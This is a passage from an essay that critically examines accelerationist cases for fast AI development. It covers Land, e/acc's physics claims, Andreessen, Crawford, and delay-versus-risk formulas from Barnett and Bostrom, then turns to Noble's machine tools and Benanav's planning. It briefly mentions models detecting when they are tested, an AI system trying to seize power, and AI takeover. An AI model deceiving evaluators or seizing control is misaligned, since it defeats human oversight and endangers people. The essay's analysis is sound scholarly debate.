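Land sees markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, often called techno-capital. His argument doesn't depend on what regulators know or on who carries the burden of proof. He explains the process by contrasting negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, switching the heating off when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction. For example, profits from computer chips pay for better design tools, which lead to better chips and more profit. Land describes commerce and industry as a runaway loop of this kind, which "grows in order to grow".

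He also thinks that it leaves people less and less time to make decisions. By the time an institution has noticed a change and argued about it, the next change has arrived, so "events increasingly just happen". This description fits cases such as a legislature debating a chatbot that its developer has already replaced, but it is less clear why anyone should welcome this loss of time.

A libertarian has particular reason not to follow Land. Hayek valued markets because they serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The clerk decides what her time is worth, and the market is good because it responds to her decision. In Land's account the process is its own end, and her wishes matter only while they help it grow. If machines became better workers, investors and customers than people, human choices would no longer help techno-capital grow, and Land could offer no reason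 to protect them. Land, who has called mankind only a temporary host, accepts this.

Hayek and Land can both oppose regulation, but Hayek values freedom because it lets people pursue their own aims, while Land values it because it removes obstacles to capital. This difference matters when someone wants to refuse a technology. A libertarian should defend a town of people who buy land together and agree to live without AI, whereas for Land such a town is a small obstacle to capital. The politics that grew up around Land's work are not very libertarian either. The New Atlantis describes disillusioned technologists who turned to Land and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, and to the idea of replacing liberal democracy with monarchy. A libertarian can accept Land's description as a warning about where markets might lead, but it would be strange for a defender of individual freedom to celebrate it.

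### E/acc: from physics to "accelerate"

The e/acc notes of July 2022 contain something like all three arguments and add a basis in physics. Beff Jezos, one of the two authors, is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whom Forbes identified in December 2023. According to Lonsdale, in *Ep 76* of his podcast American Optimist, Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google's experimental laboratory, Google X, and started e/acc to counter the degrowth and "doomer" movements.

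Beff Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that organises itself. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work, such as lukewarm air. England studied what happens to matter when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy, as when sunlight falls on chemicals in a pond. Some arrangements of the molecules absorb more of this energy than others and can use it to rearrange themselves. They then release the energy as heat, which makes the change hard to reverse. Over time the matter can settle into forms that look well suited to the energy source. England called this dissipative adaptation.

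Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of England's principle, because an organism that copies itself creates more consumers of energy. Intelligence does the same thing faster, since an animal that notices where food grows doesn't have to wait for its species to evolve.

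They then extend the argument from organisms to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms" made of many people. In a market, these compete for resources, and money tends to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore see capitalism itself as a form of intelligence that finds and uses energy. Because greater intelligence finds more energy, they expect the universe to favour it too, with artificial intelligence as the next stage. This process leads to what they call the technocapital singularity. They advise helping the process along and following the "will of the universe".

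### Does the physics support it?

England's published results are much more limited than this. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived a lower bound on the heat that something must give off when it copies itself. The bound rises if the thing copies itself faster or is more durable. He estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum, and he found this efficiency remarkable. His calculation doesn't imply that a bacterium does better by producing more heat. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) disputes even the bound. He argues that copying and decay are separate physical processes, because dead organisms turn into waste and not back into the food they came from. He concludes that no universal law can link the two processes in the way people usually read England's result.

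The word "exponentially" probably comes from a later result. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared the chances of two possible outcomes, which we can call A and B, for a system driven by outside energy. In simplified notation their equation is:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of an outcome, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that would produce the outcome. R is the chance of the process running backwards, which is higher when there are few barriers on the way. Ψ is the average heat released, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies. Because the left side is a logarithm, extra heat makes an outcome exponentially more likely, but only if the other terms stay the same, which they usually don't. An outcome that releases a lot of heat can still be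 very unlikely if few arrangements produce it or if large barriers stand in the way.

Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to real physical systems is unclear. He cites a simulation of toy chemistry by England and two colleagues in which the system ended up in states that absorbed energy less well than its earlier ones.

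*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics and examines what it predicts. The essay compares a patch of soil containing a tree with the same patch after the tree has died. Both turn sunlight into heat at about the same rate, so the heat term gives no particular reason to expect a tree. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth but has no life. The essay also notes that England's theory assumes an outside source of energy. Earth has one, but as far as anyone knows the observable universe does not, so the theory can't show what the universe as a whole favours. This seems to me the most damaging physical objection, because e/acc's conclusion is about the universe.

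### From what happens to what is good

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour ever greater use of energy, it would not follow that people should help increase it. This is the is-ought objection, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. An argument with a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise, because descriptions of how things are can't by themselves show how they ought to be.

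Before the phrase "will of the universe", the notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord mostly describe what they think tends to happen. The phrase turns that tendency into a wish, which people can obey or defy. In a comment, a reader objected with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor were right about the science, the woman would still want treatment.

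*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) takes the same step. It calls the growth of complex systems a "physical imperative" and answers the question of whether growth should stop with "an unequivocal no". An ethical imperative is an instruction, but a physical one would be something that happens whether or not anyone agrees. If growth were a physical imperative, nobody could halt it, and asking whether it should stop would be pointless.

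People have also drawn different advice from thermodynamics. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel prize in 1909 and proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" in 1912: "Waste not free energy". Ostwald wanted people to treasure free energy and make the best use of it, which seems to support insulating houses more than building data centres as fast as possible. He and the founders of e/acc accept the same laws of physics, but their advice differs because they hold different values, which physics can't supply.

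E/acc's best reply is to admit this and state the value openly. A participant in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong discussion, notes that Verdon has said a world with less consciousness would be worth less than a world with more. If conscious life is good, physics is needed only to work out how to preserve and spread it. This version can draw on two claims from the notes. The first is that a civilisation that stays on Earth and tries to keep everything as it is will eventually fail, because most free energy lies beyond the solar system. The second is that a more intelligent civilisation has a better chance of lasting.

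That argument no longer derives an ought from an is, and plenty of people would accept its moral premise, but it now depends very little on thermodynamics. Someone can value conscious life as much as Verdon does and still think that rushing to build powerful AI might end it. That person and Verdon disagree about how AI systems will behave, which nobody can settle with England's equations. A civilisation can also keep adapting while it spends five extra years testing a dangerous technology, and that delay is trivial compared with the time it would take to reach another star.

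### Many competing AIs

The other half of the notes is about control, and its argument doesn't depend on the claims about entropy. Beff Jezos and bayeslord's doubts about steering an economy from the top are close to Hayek's, but they go further. They think even a government that could observe everything would fail, because officials can only use models that humans can understand. This is an odd argument for people who expect AI to surpass human understanding, since a government could use AI too.

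E/acc's proponents defend competition using Fisher's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. In their version, average fitness improves at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies. For example, if half the firms in an industry grow by 20 per cent a year and half don't grow, the faster ones make up more of the industry each year and its average growth rate rises. But if every firm grows by 10 per cent, the average stays the same. So e/acc wants many different AI systems and objects to regulation that would make them alike.

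Its supporters base a theory of safety on this. They argue that customers will abandon an AI system that behaves badly, and that if one system tries to seize power, many others of similar strength can resist it. A single controlled system has no such rivals, and the notes warn that a hierarchy can't withstand corruption at the top. The participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks the real dispute between e/acc and its opponents is whether markets are "inherently aligning", meaning that competition will make AI do what people want. One reason people give for releasing open models is also that it allows many suppliers.

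The worry about a corrupt centre is a good one, because whoever controlled the only powerful AI would be very hard to remove. But Fisher's theorem is weak support for the rest of the argument. Fitness in biology means leaving more descendants, and its nearest equivalent in a market is growth, which a company can achieve with an addictive product as well as a useful one. Variation is also safe only when failures stay small, as when a badly run restaurant closes and its neighbours carry on. If one AI system among a thousand helped someone release a deadly virus, the good behaviour of the other 999 might not make up for it. Competition would probably protect people fairly well against an AI that tried to dominate the others, but much less well against harms that are easy to cause and hard to defend against.

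O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want economies to stop pursuing growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they worry more about e/acc's faith in markets than about its faith in technology. They think AI trained within an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too. That prediction is speculative, but it points to the assumption e/acc needs most, that competition rewards roughly what people want.

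### Non-human successors

E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning its members don't much mind whether future minds run on cells or chips. The notes describe some of them, including Verdon, as post-humanists. They expect intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to other stars, and they compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They write that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared its descendants.

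Critics sometimes take this as approval of human extinction. Verdon denies it, and the charge seems unfair as a description of what he wants. But he may be wrong about consciousness. The notes dismiss worries about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, on the grounds that evolution would put them at a disadvantage. The only support they give is the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and nobody knows whether that is true. If it is false, unconscious machines could win the competition, which would be a disaster by Verdon's own standard.

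A libertarian should also object that, even if the successors were conscious and happy, the people they replaced might not have consented. Individual rights are supposed to protect people from losing their lives or property for the sake of a better overall outcome, and the notes include no such protection. Their standard for judging outcomes is the growth of civilisation and intelligence, much as Land's is the growth of capital.

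### E/acc and Verdon by 2026

E/acc has always been less strict than its founding text. Many people joined for the optimism and the jokes, and its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis. Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work valuable "reliability engineering", while hoping that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" would lose.

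The name e/acc spread quickly among investors in 2023. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added it to his online profile, as did Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto that October carried similar ideas to a larger audience. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, some technology executives cited e/acc by name when calling for deregulation. O'Neill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that accelerationism is influencing how companies develop AI.

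It's hard to tell how much of that influence to attribute to e/acc. Washington has moved towards what the movement wanted, for example when the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. But Thierer argued for permissionless innovation years before Beff Jezos became known, and the coalition letter of January 2026 appeals to national security and a predictable legal standard rather than to entropy. E/acc probably did more to change what people in technology felt able to say in public than to supply the arguments that governments use.

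Verdon founded Extropic, a hardware start-up working on thermal computing, which tries to use the random jitter of heat in a circuit to do calculations more efficiently than ordinary chips. If it works, AI would need less energy for each calculation, in keeping with Ostwald's principle that energy should not be wasted.

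## The techno-optimist case: delay costs lives

Techno-optimists argue for speed because people are dying whom better technology could save. About 60 million people die every year. If AI will eventually prevent most deaths from disease and old age, each year of delay could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. People can find this persuasive without accepting a theory of capitalism or the e/acc founders' arguments from physics about entropy. But moving fast could also kill people, so a complete argument has to compare the dangers of speed and delay.

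### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen (2023) begins his argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". He says a growing economy pays for research and social welfare as well as consumer goods, while people in a stagnant one end up fighting over what already exists. In his account, growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He thinks populations are falling across the developed world and resources have sharp limits, so technology is "the only perpetual source of growth".

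Techno-optimists argue that AI matters more than other inventions because every invention depends on intelligence. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could help find new cures and prevent car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

None of this depends on free markets, which Andreessen defends separately with Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge and an estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He calls his position accelerationism and borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. But he says the machine "works for us", whereas Land thinks it will need people only for a while.

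The claims about growth and technology are mostly right. Early deaths have become far rarer as countries have grown richer, and vaccines, one of Andreessen's examples, are a large part of the reason. But some people die for lack of technology that has existed for decades, which weakens his claim that more technology can solve any material problem. Children still die of measles, usually because a cheap vaccine never reached them. AI might help a health ministry plan its clinics, but the ministry would still need money to pay the nurses.

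In his claim about AI, he also doesn't distinguish between making systems more capable and using them more widely. Preventing car crashes mostly requires getting self-driving cars onto the roads, while curing Alzheimer's disease may require systems much more capable than today's. A ban on training stronger models might therefore delay a cure for Alzheimer's without delaying the adoption of self-driving cars.

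The charge of murder is hard to take seriously, because a regulator who holds up a drug until the trials are finished is trying to prevent deaths. The charge would also apply to far too many people, since an investor who funds a video game instead of a medical AI company has kept some life-saving AI from existing.

A bigger problem is that Andreessen counts the deaths that slower AI development would cause but not any that faster development might cause. He dismisses existential risk, and VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* lists among his enemies a field that works on lesser harms. His conclusion would follow easily if AI carried no risk of catastrophe, because delay would do harm and bring hardly any benefit. If there is some risk, he needs to weigh the deaths from delay against the possible deaths from moving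 faster, and he never does.

### Crawford: safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological and economic progress, is about as enthusiastic as Andreessen but much more interested in what could go wrong. He argues in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, not in themselves. He finished the series of essays in October 2025. MIT Press will likely publish a revised version in early 2027, according to Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*.

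Crawford bases his view of risk on the history of older technologies. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation from unshielded machines. Engineers made these technologies safe by learning from accidents. This method was reliable, but "people had to die" first. Over the twentieth century, societies came to demand more testing in advance. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford calls this rational, because people whose lives are already safe have more to lose from a dangerous invention. He wants supporters of technology to eagerly look for AI's dangers and fix them, but not "in order to slow or stop progress".

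In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a debate with Clara Collier, Crawford supports thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, and something like responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready before it builds or releases a more capable model. He opposes any new agency that must approve AI systems before release, and any licensing of chips, computing clusters or training runs.

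These commitments may conflict. A test is only useful if somebody will act on a bad result, and a developer whose safeguards are not ready has to wait. So Crawford seems committed to slowing down sometimes, as long as the developer decides, not a government. He and a cautious regulator would then disagree mainly about whether companies will keep such promises when a competitor is about to overtake them.

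Crawford also declines to give a probability of catastrophe, because he thinks there are too many unknowns. Collier replied that most of the arguments for AI risk concern existing technology and the next few decades, and that treating the matter as unknowable would mean having no idea whether AI will transform the world or barely change it. She is right that this is a strong claim. It also favours neither side, since without an estimate of the danger of going ahead, nobody can show that a delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

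The history of seat belts and X-rays may also be a poor guide to AI. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* is a reply to Andreessen that uses "techno-humanism" in a different sense from Crawford's. It compares techno-optimism to early economists' theories, which were often right about the economies of their time but wrong about later ones.

### What a year's delay has to buy

Andreessen does not compare launching now with waiting a year for more safety work. Suppose a developer could launch a very powerful AI today. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, d the share of people who die in an ordinary year, and r the amount by which a year of safety work would lower p. If we count only people who are alive now, and assume that a successful launch would greatly lengthen every survivor's life, then an extra year of ordinary life matters very little to each person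 compared with the chance of being alive after a successful launch.

If the launch happens today, that chance is 1 − p. If the developer waits a year, each person has to survive the year and then the safer launch, so waiting is better when

(1 − d)(1 − p + r) > 1 − p

which rearranges to

r > (1 − p)d / (1 − d)

With 60 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, the annual death rate d is about 0.73 per cent. If the risk p is 10 per cent, the threshold is about 0.66 percentage points, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it would reduce the risk to below 9.34 per cent.

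To be worthwhile, a one-year delay needs to remove less than a hundredth of the risk if p is 50 per cent, but nearly three-quarters of it if p is 1 per cent. If p is smaller than d, no one-year delay can be worthwhile, even one that made the launch perfectly safe, because more people would die during the wait than the launch would be expected to kill. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree completely about a pause if one puts the risk at half a per cent and the other at 50 per cent.

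The calculation treats the launch of the AI and the arrival of its cures as a single event. Even if cures always came ten years after the launch, a year's delay would postpone them by a year, and roughly as many people would miss them. How long a delay holds up the cures matters more than this gap. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and trained staff. If these are the bottleneck, and people keep working on them during a pause, a year without more powerful AI might hold up the cures by only three months. The threshold would then fall to about 0.16 points. It would also fall if AI lengthened lives only modestly, because people would have less to gain from an early launch.

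Future generations change the result far more. Suppose a catastrophe would also prevent all future lives, and that those lives together are worth F times the lives of everyone alive now. A year's delay costs future people almost nothing, so the threshold becomes

r > (1 − p)d / (1 − d + F)

| Risk without delay (p) | Other assumptions | Cut in risk needed from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Only people alive now count | 0.73 points |
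| 10% | Only people alive now count | 0.66 points |
| 50% | Only people alive now count | 0.37 points |
| 10% | As above, but the delay holds up cures by only three months | 0.16 points |
| 10% | Future generations count for nine times as much as people alive now | 0.07 points |

### Barnett against the longtermist case for caution

Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, think F should be much larger than nine. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread through space could support more than 10^23 human lives. On that estimate, F is over ten trillion and the threshold is almost zero, so any delay that reliably lowered the risk of extinction, even slightly, would be worth the deaths it caused.

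Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. He rejects this reasoning but still weighs delay against the risk of extinction. He favours faster AI because he expects it to benefit people alive today, mainly through medicine and prosperity. He says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point.

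The formula gives the same answer as Barnett in both cases. At the present rate, about 7 per cent of people alive now would die in ten years, so if p is 10 per cent, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 6.8 percentage points to break even. Barnett estimates that such a delay would cause nearly a billion deaths, which is too high, since the current rate gives about 600 million. His examples are also easier to judge than most real proposals for a pause, because they lie far from the threshold on either side.

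Barnett argues, against Bostrom, that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the earth with no intelligent life, whereas an AI that did so would still exist and could build its own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett considers this a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but not the loss of the whole future. On this view, F largely drops out, leaving only the comparison for people alive now.

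One objection is that the successors might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would be worth nothing to anyone. Barnett sees no good reason to believe that only biological brains can have experiences that matter. He may be right, but his argument works only if he is extraordinarily sure. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the machines' future would be as good as ours still has to count a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That leaves F at more than 100 billion and the threshold still practically zero. This argument alone therefore can't refute anyone who is willing to multiply by 10^23.

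Barnett's doubts about prediction are more effective because they apply to the multiplication. He points out that nobody defends a war or a housing policy by its effects in a billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Supporters who justify a delay by the far future would have to show that it makes a permanent difference and doesn't just postpone a transition to AI control, which he and his co-founders consider nearly inevitable. A longtermist can answer that extinction is an exception because we don't need forecasting skill to know that an extinct species stays extinct. That shows extinction would be permanent, but not that a particular pause would prevent it.

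Barnett's case depends on his view that p is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Like Thierer, he trusts trial and error, and he points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through widespread use. Crawford tells much the same history but emphasises the people who died along the way. Trial and error also wouldn't work for an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

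Barnett also takes the good behaviour of current models as evidence that they are not deceiving anyone, and says that deception is little more than a logical possibility. This claim was always strong, and it is out of date now that models can detect when they are being tested, though that ability doesn't prove they have hidden aims.

Some critics suggest speeding up specialised medical tools, such as AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose systems. Barnett doubts that this would save many lives. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects broad medical progress to come only from AI agents that can do many kinds of work, and he concedes that the same abilities make them dangerous. If he is right, the full benefit comes with the risk, so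 the two must be weighed against each other.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom has since done the calculation for people alive today in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that forgoing a dangerous launch wouldn't keep people safe, because 170,000 die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of existing people, though he wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not argue that this is the correct view. The paper doesn't retract *Astronomical Waste*, because it leaves future generations for later work.

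His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore gives them a higher life expectancy as long as the chance of dying in the attempt is below 97 per cent. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

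Few people propose never building superintelligence, so his timing model is more useful. Safety work shrinks the risk at a steady rate s, starting from p₀, while people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/s) ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the results. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. It rises to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and disappears if the risk is 5 per cent. The longest waits come from fairly slow safety progress combined with a high initial risk. When progress is fast, the work is soon done, and when there is almost none, waiting achieves little.

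One of Bostrom's inputs makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He sets the death rate, m₀, at a constant 2.5 per cent a year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people are not yet old, so most of the deaths reflected in his average are decades away.

In the example with a 20 per cent risk, putting the real death rate of 0.73 per cent into Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly twelve years. The first year of safety work in that example lowers the risk by about two percentage points. To justify a year's delay, the work must lower the risk by roughly two points if 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but by only about 0.6 points at the real death rate. Twelve years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but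 the right answer for this example is still several years.

If people value benefits 3 per cent less for each year of delay, Bostrom finds that the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. This is another way slow medical benefits weaken the case for hurrying. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the best date moves earlier again.

He also considers what happens if medicine improves before superintelligence arrives. He doubts this would happen quickly, because clinical trials take time and so does getting treatments to the whole world. But if ageing slowed by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks waiting 50 years for a very safe launch might make sense, since most people would live to see it. This is a problem for techno-optimists, because the more lives today's kind of AI can save, the less reason there is to rush towards a more dangerous kind.

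The best launch date also differs from person to person. At a 10 per cent risk, a healthy 20-year-old with a yearly death rate of 0.07 per cent should want a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a yearly death rate of around 5 per cent should want the delay only if it cuts the risk by nearly five percentage points. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many of the sick and old, favours an earlier launch.

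In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk. An elderly head of state or company founder who cared only about living longer would launch AGI well before most young people wanted it.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until someone has a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He argues that researchers would learn most during that pause because they could study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. This policy is much more cautious than Andreessen's, and it depends on a developer being willing to pause when it has the most to lose by doing so.

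Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. The formula for a year's delay can account for these risks, because r is what a pause would achieve in practice. If a pause handed the lead to less careful developers, r would be negative: people would die during the delay, and the eventual launch would be more dangerous.

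## The premises the three cases share

Socialists who want automation and investors who want growth rarely quote each other with approval, yet much of what they say fits a single argument. Nobody in either camp has written it out in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI will keep advancing whatever any one group does.
2. Growing productive power, meaning the ability to make more with less work, is the main route to freedom.
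3. When technology does harm, the wrong institutions are to blame.
4. So the remedy is better institutions and more technology.

The last line is the conclusion. If people can remove the harm by changing institutions, they don't need to give up the technology, and if AI is coming anyway, they would gain little by trying to. Each tradition has its own version of the argument, and some barely accept parts of it.

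| | Socialists | Libertarians such as Hayek and Thierer | Land and e/acc | Techno-optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep advancing | Poor fit. Srnicek thinks bans would fail, but he and Williams also thought capitalism was holding technology back. | Poor fit. Thierer fears that regulators could stifle AI, as he says they did nuclear power. | Land thinks the process runs itself, and e/acc thinks physics favours it. | Poor fit for Andreessen, who thinks people can slow AI and will cost lives if they do. Barnett thinks AI control is nearly inevitable. |
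| Productive power brings freedom | Machines do the necessary work and people gain free time. | Poor fit. Freedom means making one's own choices, and wealth is mostly a result of it. | Poor fit. Growth is the goal, whether or not it makes people free. | Growth frees people from poverty, disease and early death. |
| Institutions cause the harm | Private owners use machines for profit. | Regulators block useful products and protect large companies. | Poor fit for Land, who doesn't separate technology from capital. E/acc blames central control. | Poor fit for Crawford, who thinks new machines can be dangerous in themselves. Andreessen blames people who slow progress. |
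| Better institutions and more technology | Common ownership, shorter hours and automation. | Freedom to innovate, with lawsuits when something goes wrong. | Poor fit for Land, who offers people no remedy. E/acc wants many competing AI systems. | Free markets for Andreessen, and better testing and safeguards for Crawford. |

The claim that AI will advance regardless fits the three cases worst. Williams and Srnicek opened their manifesto by calling for a modernity that free-market capitalism is "inherently unable to generate", so they can't have expected it to arrive by itself. Andreessen called delay a form of murder, which assumes that somebody is able to delay AI. Most of these writers probably share only the weaker belief that no single company, town or movement can stop AI.

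### Is technology neutral?

People who blame institutions for the harm a technology does rely on the neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology has no politics of its own, so its effects depend on who uses it. They need this premise because giving a machine to a new owner wouldn't remove a harm caused by its design. When the World Socialist Web Site (2025) defended its chatbot, it blamed "the destructive ways in which capitalism misuses technology". Other socialists point to the planning systems of Amazon and Walmart. *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* sums up their thinking as a question: if capitalists can plan, why can't socialists?

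Libertarians rely on the same idea when they argue that courts should punish people who misuse AI and leave its makers alone. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) objects that this puts all the responsibility on users and calls the design of any technology "a moral act".

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", Winner argues that a design can settle a question a community would otherwise have to settle some other way. A speed bump, for example, slows every car on the street, whichever party runs the council and whatever the drivers think of speed limits.

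### Noble's machine tools

The best-known historical evidence against neutrality concerns metal-cutting machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines. Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979) compares two ways of automating them that were developed after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, and replaying the tape produced identical parts. With numerical control, programmers in an office turned the drawing of a part into coded instructions. Record-playback needed a machinist's skill for every new part, which managers hoped to avoid with numerical control.

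Record-playback could work to the same tolerance as numerical control, a thousandth of an inch, and it needed no programmers or computers. Small workshops might well have wanted it, but manufacturers hardly tried to sell it. An engineer at General Electric, which had worked on both systems, told Noble that numerical control put managers firmly in charge of production, and asked "why shouldn't we have it?" Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut factory why the operators didn't write their own programs, since most were simple. The managers gave technical reasons, and after Noble had answered each one, they admitted that they didn't want the operators to write programs.

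Control wasn't the only motive, since Noble acknowledges that the US Air Force needed complicated aircraft parts that record-playback couldn't make, and that numerical control promised larger savings on labour and tooling. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force paid to put more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov says Noble demonstrated that capital systematically chose machines that moved knowledge from workers to managers, "even at the cost of efficiency". That claim is too strong, because Noble complained that reliable figures on what the machines cost and saved were rarely available.

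A libertarian could even read this history as a case against government. Public money created the market for numerical control, and the Air Force standardized a programming language so complicated that most small firms couldn't afford to use it.

The machines also disappointed the managers. Cutting tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed skilled people beside the machines. Operators often turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 per cent, and some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent.

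According to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reviewers were sharply divided over Noble's later book on the subject. In a December 1984 exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, the president of a tool and die company wrote that small workshops used numerical control under an experienced machinist, which was "the opposite of deskilling". He thought job shops had about 90 per cent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey that found 60 per cent of them in plants with more than 100 employees, but he also doubted that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills.

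Noble's own comparison of two factories supports that doubt. Both used much the same later machines, which let operators edit the programs on the shop floor. Managers at General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, forbade this and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had a similar workforce and made similar parts, the operators did the editing, which gave them more control than the workers in Lynn had.

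The strict neutrality thesis is false, since record-playback and numerical control favoured different people from the start, but institutions can still change much of how a machine affects its users. That is enough to support reforming the AI industry, but it gives less support to a socialist who also wants speed. If a design carries the priorities of whoever paid for it, faster development under the present owners will produce more systems that socialists then have to rebuild.

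Record-playback also looks worse for workers now than it did in 1979. It protected machinists because a machinist had to make the first copy of each new part. An AI agent trained on recordings of office staff may be able to do tasks that nobody recorded, in which case the employer keeps the agent and doesn't need the staff to teach it again.

### Benanav's plan for an economy with many goals

Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, wants to change who pays for new technology and why. He describes the latest version of his plan in an interview, Benanav and Elvander's *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future* (2026). He argues that under capitalism, everything is valued as a sum of money, and the purpose of investment is to make that sum grow. He wants sustainability, care, good work and material security to count directly, without being converted into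 a common score.

His main device is a pair of digital currencies. People would spend credits on consumer goods, while firms would pay their running costs in points. Firms could not convert points into credits for their managers, accumulate points indefinitely or use them to expand.

Suppose a bakery could cut its costs by moving its staff to night shifts. Today the owner could keep the savings or put them towards a second bakery, and an owner who did so might drive a rival who didn't out of business. Under Benanav's rules the savings couldn't be used for either purpose, so the bakers could choose to sleep at night instead. Their budget and market prices would still give them a reason not to waste flour.

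To open a second shop, the bakery would apply to an Investment Board for its industry, made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public. A public system of statistics would forecast the effects of each proposal but make no decisions. Benanav used to call it the Data Matrix and now calls it a "common ledger", because the old name sounded like science fiction. Other committees would coordinate changes that affect many industries at once, such as cutting emissions or shortening the working week.

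Benanav keeps markets partly because he agrees with Hayek that knowledge is scattered, but he disagrees with him about goals. A hospital can learn from prices that nurses are in short supply, but Benanav thinks only a democratic process can settle whether a society should prefer more nursing to lower emissions.

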